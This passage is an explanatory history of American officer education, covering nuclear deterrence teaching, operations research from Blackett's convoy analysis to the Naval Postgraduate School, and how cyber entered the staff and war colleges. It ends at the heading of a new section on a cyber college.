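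The planners also could not fairly be expected to have read Schelling, whose first book on the subject came out in 1960, while they were writing the plan. Brodie's argument had been in print for 14 years, and he had taught it to some of the country's most promising officers, but it had little visible effect on the plan. Civilian ideas did reach the planners after 1961, as instructions from above. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon. They pressed for choices short of an all-out attack, and the next version of the plan offered several.

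By the 1970s some officers were making this kind of argument themselves. Colonel Ronald Roberge, the Army War College's director of nuclear warfare studies, had a nuclear engineering degree and had spent three years working on nuclear policy for the Joint Chiefs. In a memorandum for the college, *The Nuclear Threat as an Instrument of National Policy*, Roberge (1977) quoted Kahn and treated deterrence as a comparison of gain and risk. In an argument with the same structure as Schelling's, he suggested that the fear of escalation might let the United States oppose Soviet interventions that it could not credibly threaten to answer with all-out war.

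A version of the idea also got into Army doctrine. If NATO used nuclear weapons in Europe, it would fire them in limited packages to show the enemy that it was holding back. In *Improving US Theater Nuclear Doctrine*, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Sollinger (1983) objected that the enemy might see only a nuclear attack. He called it "risky if not stupid" to assume that the other side would read a barrage as restraint amid the confusion of a battlefield. He thought the enemy would more likely return fire. He had found a real gap in the theory, which deals much more with sending signals than with whether a general under bombardment can read them.

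### A contraction in two stages

Some officer courses already taught little about nuclear weapons by the end of the Cold War, although people who regret the loss of nuclear education usually date it from then. Sollinger found that the Army's course for infantry captains spent 6 of its 1,040 hours purely on nuclear matters. The course for tank captains listed 37 hours on nuclear, biological and chemical warfare together. Twelve of those were examinations, and less than half of the rest concerned nuclear weapons. Both courses had longer exercises that mentioned nuclear or chemical weapons, but Sollinger doubted that students paid the weapons much attention when the main task was to write an ordinary plan of attack. At the time the United States had about 6,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. These courses covered fighting rather than deterrence, and their students were junior to those at the war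 colleges, so we can infer little from them about how much strategy a colonel learned.

The Air War College's course had also changed. By the late 1960s it spent more time on military capabilities, and the Air Force was sending fewer students because of the Vietnam War. Independent study took up much of the curriculum in the 1970s, and one commission said the curriculum contained too much management. In 1975 a Pentagon committee recommended giving a third of the course to aerospace warfare. Wadle and Venable, who teach in the system themselves, tell this history to show that the college never stopped studying war. It also shows that any one subject could easily lose time in the course, since the balance shifted about once a decade for reasons unconnected with nuclear weapons.

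The larger cut came after 1991. According to Hardy, arms treaties and the easy conventional victory in the Gulf War reduced demand for nuclear teaching at the Army's staff college. President George H. W. Bush's decisions of 1991 and 1992 then removed the Army's nuclear shells and short-range missiles, and the Field Artillery School ended most of its nuclear training. The Army later spent two decades fighting insurgents, and by 2019 Hardy could find "virtually no curriculum" on nuclear matters in the ordinary schooling of its officers.

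The remaining teaching was mostly for specialists. The Army kept a specialist track for nuclear and counterproliferation officers, and the Defense Nuclear Weapons School at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico continued to teach people the services assigned to nuclear work. Its courses lasted from a few hours to several days, according to *DoD School Meets Service Nuke Weapons Training Needs* (1997), an article distributed by DVIDS, the military's news service. Saxton and Cancian write in *Nuclear Nexus* (2020) that nuclear warfighting also became largely the business of Strategic Command, the joint headquarters for nuclear forces, and that the rest of the military had little to do with it.

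In August 2007 an Air Force bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered it had sent Taiwan fuses for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The defence secretary removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads and asked James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who had also worked at RAND, to lead a task force on how the Pentagon managed its nuclear weapons.

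The task force examined more than storage and paperwork. In passages that McGiffin quotes, it reported a "distressing degree of inattention" to nuclear deterrence among senior military and civilian leaders, named a lack of education as one cause, and predicted that understanding would decline further. Schlesinger told reporters that the Pentagon had largely forgotten the doctrine of deterrence. General Kevin Chilton, a former head of Strategic Command, later wrote that three generations of Air Force officers might never have encountered the arguments of Kahn and Schelling.

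Yet studying strategists such as Schelling would not have stopped anyone from loading the wrong missiles. That mistake resulted from poor inspection and record-keeping, which training can correct. The task force may still have been right about senior leaders, but the two incidents were not evidence for its point, though they did make people in Washington willing to listen to it.

### Which explanation fits?

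Hardy's main explanation, falling demand, fits the timing after 1991 and applies to every service. It doesn't explain why the infantry course spent only six hours on nuclear instruction in the early 1980s, when a nuclear war in Europe was the Army's main worry. Arms reductions explain much of the decline in the Army, which gave up all its nuclear weapons, but much less of it in the Air Force, which kept its bombers and land-based missiles and still alarmed the task force.

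Careers probably matter more there. When the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command in 1992, ambitious officers lost a way to rise by knowing about nuclear war. McGiffin adds that by 2019 most people below the rank of colonel had spent their service on deployments such as Iraq and Afghanistan and had little or no experience of facing a comparable power. Officers outside the nuclear specialism had few reasons to study the subject, and the specialists went to their own short courses. This account is plausible, but figures on who won promotion would strengthen it.

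Crowded timetables alone are the weakest explanation, because the schools have always been short of time and still kept plenty of other old subjects. But when demand for a subject falls, a full timetable makes it lose hours quickly, because there is always other material to fill them. Falling demand seems the best general explanation, with disarmament contributing in the Army and the loss of a career path contributing in the Air Force. This ranking is tentative because nobody has published hours for the war colleges decade by decade. Several of the people who describe the decline, including McGiffin, also run or supply nuclear courses.

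### The revival

The Air Force began by teaching people already in nuclear jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Nuclear Course Launches* describes Nuclear 300, a five-day course at Kirtland on deterrence theory, nuclear policy, accident response, and weapon safety and effects. Time magazine linked the course to the handling failures and reported that it was open to senior sergeants, staff officers, and majors and lieutenant colonels leading squadrons.

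McGiffin, an associate dean at the Air Force's School of Strategic Force Studies, wanted to go much further and give everyone in the armed forces, including dentists and cooks, a basic lesson every two or three years. People who worked on deterrence would take a graduate certificate or a master's degree, and a small group of future advisers would study for a master's or a doctorate. According to DVIDS's *Nuclear Weapons and Strategy Minor builds strategic deterrence expertise*, the Air Force Academy offers a minor in nuclear weapons and strategy, so cadets can now start studying the subject before they become officers.

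Teaching nuclear strategy to ordinary majors and colonels required direction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Special Areas of Emphasis for Joint Professional Military Education* (2019) directed every joint course to cover six topics, including strategic deterrence, in the 2020 and 2021 academic years. The chairman listed strategic deterrence again for 2024 and 2025. Since 2020, the courses have also had to cover nuclear capabilities and concepts as a permanent topic.

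The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then surveyed all 23 joint programmes for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels about what they were teaching (*Nuclear Enterprise*, 2025). Every programme reported that its compulsory courses included some nuclear deterrence as of October 2024.

| School | Core courses | Core courses with some nuclear deterrence | Electives with some |
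|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense University (Washington colleges) | 37 | 12 | 6 |
| Joint Forces Staff College | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| National Intelligence University | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Army Command and General Staff College | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Army War College | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| Naval War College | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Air University | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Marine Corps University | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| Space Force programme at Johns Hopkins | 13 | 8 | 3 |

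Air University, which includes the Air War College, is well ahead, as expected, since the Air Force operates the bombers and land-based missiles. The table may overstate the revival, though, because a course counts even if it mentions the subject only briefly. Using a stricter test, the auditors found that 23 of the 71 courses in the third column mention nuclear deterrence in their stated aims, which is about one in eight of all core courses. Those aims also vary a lot. The Joint Forces Staff College lists "Understand nuclear deterrence" among its aims, while one National Defense University course has students analyse how Strategic Command measures whether deterrence is working.

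Some schools also rely on outside experts. The Army's nuclear agency has been helping the Army's colleges since 2020, and its officials told GAO that nuclear deterrence education had "atrophied". They were optimistic about expanding it, largely because of Russia and the war in Ukraine. Teaching was responding to renewed demand, much as it had shrunk when demand fell in the 1990s.

The new teaching also tries to reconnect fighting and deterring, an approach called conventional-nuclear integration. This means planning for conventional forces to keep operating under a limited nuclear attack and to coordinate their movements with any American nuclear strike. A 2022 Army strategy calls for new lessons on the subject. Hardy had earlier suggested that a course could include extracts from Schelling and Brodie, a study of why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, and planning exercises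 in which students route their troops around fallout. Staff at the American commands for Europe and the Pacific say officers now also face these problems in wargames, including how a conventional war might turn nuclear.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon define nuclear deterrence for the schools, after several programmes said a clear definition could help. The Pentagon at first agreed in part, but in February 2026, according to GAO, it said a single definition would not help. Instead, in the 2027–28 academic year, all the joint staff and war college programmes are to adopt a deterrence education framework proposed by Strategic Command. They will have to fit it in alongside the changes Hegseth ordered in November, which are due the same year.

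## How did operations research become something officers study?

Operations research, like nuclear strategy, owed much to civilian scientists. The US Navy first employed them as operations researchers in 1942, but by 1951 it was teaching its own officers to do the same work.

### Scientists in the operations room

Navies had asked scientists for help before, usually with equipment. In 1917 the inventor Thomas Edison, who chaired an advisory board for the US Navy, studied where and when submarines were sinking merchant ships. Only 6% of the sinkings had happened at night, and owners were still sending ships along their peacetime routes. Edison advised that ships cross the danger zone at night and shelter in shallow harbours by day. Story found little sign that anyone followed this advice. He blames the board's position, because its members were civilians advising a civilian secretary and were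 organizationally distant from the commanders who could have acted on it.

The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had fought at Jutland as a naval officer, wanted scientists to work inside military headquarters. In a 1941 note, "Scientists at the Operational Level", he argued that they needed combat reports, signals and track charts, which secrecy kept out of the laboratories. He also wanted the head of each research section to answer directly to the commander-in-chief. Blackett thought Britain had put too much scientific effort into new devices and too little into using the ones it had. According to the Royal Air Force's history of its research sections, staff officers and scientists often produced the sections' results together.

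The note includes a small problem that shows what the scientists could add. Engineers calculate that weapon A is 50% more effective than weapon B, but in action A scores two successes and B scores four. Does this prove that B is better? If the engineers were right and crews used both weapons equally often, A would still get two or fewer of the six successes about 18% of the time by chance. So an officer who dropped A on this evidence could easily be making a mistake.

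Better reasoning about existing weapons could also bring quick gains. In a review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, McCue describes how British aircraft first attacked U-boats with depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down. Planners had based this setting on how deep a U-boat could get in the 50 seconds or so that usually passed between its dive and the aircraft's arrival. Few attacks did any damage. Blackett's colleague E. J. Williams saw that a submarine that had been under for 50 seconds could also have moved sideways in any direction, so crews had little chance of hitting it, but they could hit those that were slow to dive and still near the surface. He recommended shallower settings and tighter patterns, and the proportion of successful attacks rose sharply.

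Some commanders resented this sort of advice. When Blackett and Williams proposed sending more bombers on anti-submarine patrols over the Bay of Biscay, Air Marshal John Slessor objected. He accepted that statistics were invaluable but thought it dangerous to imagine that anyone could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue, a naval analyst himself, judges that events mostly supported their forecast.

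Blackett's note helped start the main American group. In early 1942 Captain Wilder Baker, who was setting up an anti-submarine unit for the Atlantic Fleet, came across it and asked for scientists. Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited the first seven. Within months the group had produced the Navy's first standard manual for searching for and attacking submarines, and by the end of the war it had 73 members. Morse sent members out to work with commanders but wouldn't let them claim credit for victories, because they had not made the decisions. According to Story, this helped keep the group in favour with the Navy.

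### How large should a convoy be?

The best-known wartime problem was how large to make convoys. If an attack sinks four ships whatever the convoy's size, a 40-ship convoy loses 10% of its ships and an 80-ship convoy loses 5% (the numbers are illustrative).

The larger convoy is also easier to guard. Merchant ships fill an area and escorts patrol its edge. Doubling the number of ships doubles the area but lengthens the edge by only about 41%, because the edge grows with the square root of the area. If two 40-ship convoys with six escorts each combine, the new convoy has twelve escorts, and the gaps between them are about 30% smaller.

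Blackett compared data on convoys of different sizes and found that the number of ships lost hardly depended on convoy size, which contradicted Royal Navy doctrine. Another analyst later worked out the geometric argument about the convoy's edge. Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic. Story credits Morse's group with the same finding about losses.

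An American analysis, *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, tested the idea on 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The table's last column is a rough calculation from the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
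| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

Losses stayed at about one ship per convoy whatever the convoy's size, even though large convoys had almost no more escorts than small ones. The analysts reasoned that a typical torpedo could cross only three or four columns of ships before running out of fuel, so extra columns on the far side gave the U-boat no more targets. Large convoys were also harder to find than the same ships sailing separately. The analysts estimated that a submarine could detect 64 ships together at about four times the range of one ship. But there was only one group to find instead of 64 separate ships, so grouping them cut the number of sightings to about a sixteenth.

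The Allies enlarged their convoys in 1943 and losses fell steeply. Larger convoys were only part of the reason, since the Allies were also adding escorts and aircraft and improving their weapons and tactics.

A commander needed to question this model before risking ships on it, but he didn't need to know how to build it. The wartime evidence suggests four questions he could ask.

- Over what range does the main assumption hold? It fails for small convoys. When American submarines attacked Japanese convoys, average losses rose from 0.36 ships in convoys of two to 1.07 in convoys of ten. An officer organising six coastal ships could not assume that adding a few more would leave losses unchanged.
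- Were the cases comparable? Faster convoys lost far fewer ships than slow ones when sailing east, but the difference was small when they sailed west. The analysts suspected that air cover was the reason, since eastbound convoys generally took a more northerly route, within reach of aircraft from Iceland. Navies also tended to add escorts where the danger was greatest, which can make escorts look less useful than they are.
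- What could the enemy change? The argument about the edge assumes that U-boats have to slip past the escorts. As early as 1940, British naval staff worried that they might instead fire long-range torpedoes into the whole convoy from outside. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, calculate that a convoy with four times as many ships would then be twice as likely to stop each torpedo. They simulated this tactic against a real convoy, SC107, and the U-boats sank 1.81 ships each, compared with 1.07 in the actual battle. Their simulated escorts could not react before the first salvo, which favours the attackers, and the Germans never adopted the tactic. But a commander who knew only that large convoys had been safer so far would not have seen the danger.
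- Is the model measuring what the commander wants? The purpose of a convoy is to deliver cargo, and ships waiting for a convoy to assemble deliver nothing. American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69% of what they could have carried sailing alone. Using monthly loss rates of 4% in convoy and 20% alone, the analysts found that convoys would deliver more in total only if the war lasted longer than about six or seven months.

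Morse's group had already had trouble with the last question. During the war it looked for ways to sink the most submarines. Afterwards its successor, the Operations Evaluation Group, decided that cargo delivered over time might be a better measure. By that measure, unloading ships faster could do more good than sinking another U-boat. Edison had reached much the same view in 1917, when he argued that slow convoys lost more than they gained by zigzagging because it lengthened the voyage.

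### The Navy trains its own

After the war the Navy kept a smaller version of Morse's group, which MIT managed under contract. Officers mostly organised its work and acted as go-betweens. In 1950 Admiral Robert Carney, who had proposed the wartime anti-submarine unit, recommended teaching officers to do the analysis themselves. Story suggests two possible reasons. Scientists were taking on wider problems and might recommend tactics without an operational viewpoint, and the officers who received their advice might not understand the reasoning behind it.

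The superintendent of the Naval Postgraduate School first approached several civilian universities, without success. In December 1950, he and Jacinto Steinhardt, the head of the Operations Evaluation Group, proposed a course at the school itself. But Steinhardt had serious doubts. He thought that the Navy didn't select officers for the qualities a researcher needs, that the course was too short, and that regular sea tours would keep graduates at the level of apprentices. He also wondered whether an officer could stay objective when a superior wanted a particular answer.

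Nine officers began the course in August 1951. They studied mainly mathematics, physical science and methods that had worked in the war. When they graduated in January 1953, the school lengthened the course from six terms to eight and added a thesis, work on digital computers and an "experience tour" with a working research group. The revised course led to a master's degree.

The course still has much the same structure. *Educating Military Operations Research Practitioners* (Brown et al., 2015) describes eight quarters of study, preceded by a calculus refresher for those who need it. Students learn probability, statistics, simulation and optimisation (finding the best choice within fixed limits). They also take military subjects that civilian programmes seldom offer, such as search theory and campaign analysis. After five quarters they spend three weeks at a military or government organisation,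 collecting data for a thesis on one of its problems.

Some of this research has changed how units work. Twenty-eight master's students contributed to a long series of studies on sleep and alertness aboard warships, which led the Navy to try new watch schedules on several ships. Another project began when a graduate asked the school for help planning military flights within Iraq. Flights planned with the resulting model carried more people and freight on fewer aircraft, which reduced the number of road convoys exposed to bombs. These examples come from Brown and colleagues, who teach at the school and wrote their account after the school won a prize for its teaching, so they naturally chose successes.

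The Navy gives graduates a subspecialty code, 3211P, which marks them as qualified analysts. The *Operations Analysis* entry in the Naval Postgraduate School's current catalogue lists typical jobs for them, including analyst for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cost analyst and operations analyst at the Naval War College. By 1968 the Navy already had about 500 coded posts and had ordered trained officers to work in the subject whenever they were not on sea tours. This gave them more practice than Steinhardt had feared, although they still had to leave analysis every few years to keep up with their main careers.

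A two-year course remains difficult for officers who hope to command ships or squadrons. The Naval Postgraduate School therefore offers a shorter version, described in its *Operational Modeling and Analysis*, to line officers whose career paths rule out the full one. The Navy seems to have decided that these officers would be more useful with some training in analysis than with none. The shorter course lasts six quarters, includes joint education, ends with a capstone project instead of a thesis, and leads to the same code. The full course currently lasts seven quarters, or eight with joint education. An officer who needs joint education therefore saves about six months by taking the shorter course, but gives up the field tour and the separate courses in combat modelling and in search theory, the subject Morse's team began with.

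Enrolment has varied widely, with four students in 1957 and 119 in the 1967–68 academic year. In September 2013 the full-time master's programme had 128 students, 15 of them from other countries, and about 55 graduated each year. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Military Operations Research Community Heads to NPS for Annual Symposium* put the total at more than 4,300 graduates by 2018. Although numerous, these specialists are a small part of the officer corps, and most commanders still get their analysis from another officer.

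Some graduates have become senior commanders. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, said the course had taught him to "properly frame a problem, ask the right questions". Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, quoted on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Operations Research* website, said he had learned to be "a smart consumer" of data. Both describe judging analysis rather than producing it, and their comments suggest that commanders might keep this skill after forgetting the mathematics. Two admirals' comments can't show that the degree makes better commanders, especially as the Navy chose its students partly for their promise.

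The managers of the course also struggled continually to decide how much theory such officers need, according to *The Operations Analysis Curriculum at the Naval Postgraduate School* (1996). The Navy has a strong influence on this decision because the Pentagon office that manages the analyst subspecialty reviews the course every two years.

### The Army buys its analysis

The Army took up operations research later. According to Woods, only its air forces had used it widely during the war. Afterwards the Army relied mainly on the Operations Research Office, the Johns Hopkins group that had helped Leavenworth. The office also sent researchers to Korea.

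Its director, the geophysicist Ellis Johnson, had shown how much a scientist could achieve by working closely with operations. In 1942 he led a group at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory that studied how to blockade Japan with mines. He then put on a uniform, by his own account because the Navy found him too much of a nuisance as a civilian, and eventually directed the mining campaign for General Curtis LeMay's bombers. Johnson proposed that aircraft fly singly, at night and below 5,000 feet, rather than in formation at high altitude by day. LeMay used the same tactics for most of his bombing raids as well, and aircraft losses fell to about a tenth of their earlier rate. Between March and August 1945 the mines sank about 606 merchant ships, while the campaign lost 15 minelaying aircraft.

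A contract let the Army hire experienced scientists at once, whereas the Navy's first class took 17 months to graduate and were still beginners. But an officer who had only commissioned studies would have had trouble telling a good one from a bad one. The contract could also end, and in 1961 the Army and Johns Hopkins parted after disputes over how much independence Johnson should have. A new non-profit company took over the work.

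The Army later developed its own analysts. It sent some officers to Monterey, and under the personnel system it introduced in the 1970s, officers could hold operations research and systems analysis as a second specialty alongside a branch such as infantry or artillery. The field is now a specialist track, Functional Area 49. Since the reforms of the late 1990s, officers who enter it have usually left their original branch and spent the rest of their careers as analysts. They gain the continuity that Steinhardt thought naval officers would lack, but they are unlikely to command combat units. The Navy has kept more of its analysts on career paths that can lead to command, at the expense of regular practice in analysis.

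### McNamara and the officers who argued back

Demand for analysts grew quickly after Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961. He wanted to use systems analysis, which compares whole weapons programmes or force structures by cost and effectiveness, to decide what the services should buy. Analysts might use operations research to work out how a destroyer should search for submarines, and systems analysis to judge whether destroyers were worth their cost for fighting submarines, compared with aircraft or other submarines.

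In 1963 the Navy asked for a second nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that nobody had explored nuclear propulsion for surface warships "sufficiently to permit a rational decision" and told the Navy to make a full quantitative study. Two months later the secretary of the navy sent one, but McNamara said it still didn't contain the information he needed. If a nuclear carrier cost 50 percent more than an oil-fired one (an invented figure), the Navy would have to show that two nuclear carriers were worth more than three oil-fired ones. An admiral's experience of how useful nuclear power is at sea wouldn't settle that. The Navy built the ship, the *John F. Kennedy*, with oil-fired boilers.

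Many officers resented having to justify themselves this way to civilians, several of them economists from RAND such as Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office. Story, then a naval lieutenant, describes another source of anger. McNamara had made it clear that his office would manage the Navy if it didn't manage itself by his methods, so staffs at almost every level hurried to set up analysis branches, often with untrained people. These staffs demanded masses of data from ships, whose officers compiled it after working hours and saw few useful results. Story writes that in many wardrooms the names of the two subjects brought "sneers of derision", though few officers could say what either meant. He was hardly neutral, since he was writing a thesis for a degree in operations research, but he blames the analysts for much of the damage.

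The services nevertheless needed people who could answer McNamara in his own terms. The Air Force had been using RAND studies to support its budget claims since the 1950s, and the Navy had hired a RAND economist in 1960. In 1966 the Navy created a Systems Analysis Division under Rear Admiral Elmo Zumwalt so that the chief of naval operations could get quick studies from within the service. Two years later the division had about 50 officers. The Naval Academy began offering midshipmen a course in the subject and later made some of it compulsory. Enrolment at Monterey reached its peak for the decade. Story thought the work improved as trained officers replaced novices and senior officers learned to ask clearer questions.

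A service that trains analysts to defend its budget may get advocates rather than researchers, as Steinhardt had feared. But McNamara's civilians had preferences too, and the Navy needed its own analysts to find any weak assumptions in their studies.

### Turner brings analysis to Newport

The Navy now had specialists, but most future admirals did not go to Monterey. Zumwalt became chief of naval operations in 1970, and in 1972 he sent Vice Admiral Stansfield Turner, who had also led the Systems Analysis Division, to run the Naval War College. Turner told his first students that officers relied too much on civilians and think tanks to do their thinking, and that they would lose control of their profession unless they could match the best civilian strategists.

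Turner replaced a year built largely around visiting lecturers with three compulsory courses of roughly equal length, and made students read, write papers and sit exams. The first taught strategy through history, beginning with Thucydides. Tracy and Jensen now complain about how long Thucydides has been on the timetable. The second covered defence economics and decision-making, including how to compare the costs and effects of different forces. The third covered naval operations.

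Monterey's degree course taught only a few dozen officers a year enough mathematics to carry out a study, while Turner's second course gave everyone at the college some practice in questioning one. A few months is probably enough to learn to ask about assumptions and alternatives, but too short to learn to build a good model. The history course was a useful check because it showed students how often leaders with plausible calculations had misjudged an enemy's will to fight.

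The three-part structure of Turner's curriculum has lasted better than its economic content. Officers on the shorter Monterey course now take Strategy and War, Theater Security Decision Making, and Joint Maritime Operations, which descend from his three courses. As its title suggests, Theater Security Decision Making now deals less with comparing the costs of forces and more with how governments and commands make decisions.

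### Body counts

By the time Turner reached Newport, the Vietnam War had given many officers another reason to distrust numbers. The war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so American commanders counted enemy dead. They hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them.

Even an accurate body count would have been a poor measure of progress in Vietnam, since it left out how many new soldiers the enemy could find and who controlled the villages. The counts were also unreliable, because superiors judged units partly by them, which gave officers a reason to exaggerate and to record dead civilians as soldiers. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed the Army generals who had held commands there, and most said that units often inflated the figures. Headquarters also reported bombing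 sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped, which measured American effort rather than its results. From 1967, American advisers graded thousands of hamlets for security each month. These grades came closer to measuring progress, but they depended on advisers who could seldom spend long in any one place.

Critics blamed McNamara's faith in numbers for American failures in Vietnam. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith answered in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the war had suffered from too little analysis. Their office had no formal part in running the war, but when its staff examined battle reports, they found that the enemy had started most of the fights. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less, so the United States could not count on wearing it down. On this view, an education in analysis should teach officers to show what is wrong with a measure like the body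 count. Analysts in the field also did more modest work that suited their methods. Story mentions that they used search theory to plan boat patrols and statistics to study aircraft losses.

Enthoven and Smith were defending their own office, but their point about who started the battles was a good one. They were asking what the enemy could change, as a commander should have asked about convoys. It is less clear that teaching more officers to ask such questions would have stopped the body counts. Most of Kinnard's generals already knew the figures were inflated. A course in analysis could have helped a battalion commander explain why the number was misleading, but his superiors would still have expected him to report one, and it could still have affected his next promotion.

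## How did cyber enter the staff and war colleges?

The Pentagon opened the Department of Defense Computer Institute in 1964, when McNamara's analysts were asking the services for more and more data. Federal auditors had just produced over 100 reports on the government's shoddy use of computers, according to The Record's *Emerging from uncertainty, DOD cyber war college looks to navigate the future*. The institute later became the Information Resources Management College, a name that presents computers mainly as something to manage. Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an enemy's systems, or to protect one's own. They became a subject for future commanders much later, and some colleges took them up far more readily than others.

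### What a commander needs to know

A commander may want an enemy radar to stop working for twenty minutes while aircraft fly past. An artillery officer can quickly say whether the guns will reach it. A cyber unit has to find out which computers the radar depends on, discover a flaw in one of them, get in unnoticed, stay there, and write software that does the right damage. This can take months or years, so the commander needs to ask long before the aircraft take off. The enemy may also close the way in by accident when it updates the software.

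The effects of a cyber attack are hard to predict, because the attacking unit can seldom practise on an exact copy of the target. The attack might do nothing, or spread beyond the target. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, also infected many computers that had nothing to do with the plant. Using a software flaw may also reveal it, so a commander who uses one might not be able to use it later against a more important target.

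Legal authority is another difficulty. The same access to a network can be used for spying or for an attack, and American law puts the two under different rules and overseers. A field commander often can't approve an attack himself, so he has to know whose permission he needs and how long it will take to get.

All this matters most to officers who will plan cyber operations, but every officer depends on the military's own networks. CSBA's *Victory Over and Across Domains* describes the American military as "wholly reliant" on information technology, which enemies plan to attack. A brigade commander who never orders a cyber operation may still have to fight with the supply system down or with false positions on the map. In 2011 the U.S. Army War College held a three-day workshop on what senior officers should learn about cyberspace. Its organisers argued that commanders had to be directly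 involved because a network failure could do serious damage to operations, and that many senior leaders were poorly equipped for this.

### Six schools and a four-point scale

Two years later, Spidalieri (2013), in *Joint Professional Military Education Institutions in an Age of Cyber Threat*, compared what six American graduate schools for officers were teaching. Francesca Spidalieri was a fellow at the Pell Center, a research centre at Salve Regina University in Newport, Rhode Island. Between March and June 2013 she read the schools' websites and interviewed their staff and, at the Air War College, a student. She asked four questions:

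- Does the school have core courses in information technology, with at least part of a course on cybersecurity?
- Does it offer electives in these subjects?
- Can students take such electives at other schools or departments?
- Does it hold occasional seminars, conferences or training in cybersecurity and cyber operations?

A yes earned one point, "not specifically, but…" earned half a point, and a no earned nothing.

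| School | Score (out of 4) | What Spidalieri found |
|---|---|---|
| National Defense University | 3.5 | About 50 courses on cyber and related topics at one of its five colleges |
| Naval War College | 3.0 | At least one lecture in every core course, several electives, and wargames |
| Naval Postgraduate School | 3.0 | Technical degrees and certificates, with less on policy and law |
| Air War College | 2.0 | A course within a block on joint forces, electives, and a cyber officer in each of 16 seminar groups |
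| Marine Corps War College | 1.0 | One class within a larger course, and discussion elsewhere |
| Army War College | 0.5 | Occasional coverage in other courses, and two electives that seemed to have ended |

These scores give an occasional conference as much weight as a compulsory course. A school that taught every student 40 hours of cyber but offered nothing else would score 1, while a school with no compulsory teaching could score 3 by offering electives, letting students take more elsewhere and holding a conference each year. Spidalieri described her scores as a "notional ranking" of exposure and opportunities. Nextgov's *Military Education Falls Short on Cybersecurity Training* went further and reported that the National Defense University had the most advanced cyber curriculum, but the four questions don't measure how advanced a course is, how many hours it lasts or what students remember.

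She also published only the totals, so it isn't always clear why schools differ. The Naval War College and the Air War College both had electives and exercises on cyber but no core course devoted to it, yet their scores are a point apart. The Army War College declined to take part, so Spidalieri rated it from other material. Its score, the lowest of the six, is therefore also the least certain. Still, it is odd that two cyber electives seemed to have disappeared there so soon after the college's own workshop called for more education.

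The study is more useful for its descriptions. At the National Defense University, Spidalieri was surprised that the other four colleges had not done more with cyber despite having a specialist college next door. Their students could take its electives, but she expected that only those already interested would. The Naval War College had less to offer but spread it more widely. Captain Roy Petty, a faculty member there, said instructors tried to raise cyber at the start of every course because "if you don't your adversary will".

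Spidalieri thought commanders needed to understand law, ethics, strategy and how networks affect operations, but didn't need to learn programming or engineering. She also warned against simply applying the theory of land warfare to cyber conflict, and quoted the researchers Jan Kallberg and Bhavani Thuraisingham to explain why. They argued that Clausewitz could assume the woods and rivers on a battlefield would still be there the next day, whereas parts of a network appear and disappear during the fighting.

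Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for cyber operations, welcomed her conclusions. Its director of operations, Major General Brett Williams, said in the Pell Center's *Senior U.S. Military Schools Struggle to Include Cyber Education in Curricula* that the military had over 20 years' experience of conflict in cyberspace but had "yet to effectively integrate" it into officers' education. Williams had a stake in the matter, since his command needed other officers to understand its work, but he was also in a good position to notice if they didn't.

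### Specialists and their teachers

The Army made cyber its own branch in September 2014, giving it the same standing as infantry or artillery. A lieutenant could now join the branch and spend a whole career in it. This complete specialist track suited a subject in which skills go out of date quickly, but it did not directly help an infantry colonel at the war college who might one day have to decide whether to rely on a cyber unit's plan.

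The services have generally kept these two needs apart. Sixteenth Air Force's *It's Not Just About Cyber Anymore* calls the separation between technical cyber training and academic cyber education necessary. But the technical schools and the colleges compete for the same few people. In 2018 Cyber Command certified that all 133 of its teams had enough properly trained staff. Several officers later said it did this by moving a limited number of capable people from team to team, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD 2024). If the command couldn't fill its own teams, it probably had few experts to spare for teaching.

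The colleges could hire academics, but some professors of cybersecurity had little practical experience and others had little academic background in teaching cyber strategy, as Borghard, Montgomery and Valeriano (2021) noted in *The Challenge of Educating the Military on Cyber Strategy*. They also complained that military reading lists included fiction about cyber conflict more often than careful studies of real cases.

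They thought the Air Force Cyber College was a good example of how to deal with this. Its teachers were researchers, lawyers and reservists, so students could hear from people who had studied cyber operations and people who had carried them out. In 2021 the college was developing a master's degree in cyber strategy. It was also preparing a 12-credit distance course with the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, for officers whose jobs partly involved cyber. Aiming at these officers makes sense, since many staff officers are neither specialists nor commanders. But officers have to fit a distance course around their ordinary work, and Rodriguez (2022), in *We Need Senior Cyber Leaders. Service War Colleges Can Train Them*, considered the certificate less rigorous than what a war college could offer.

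### The college that nearly closed

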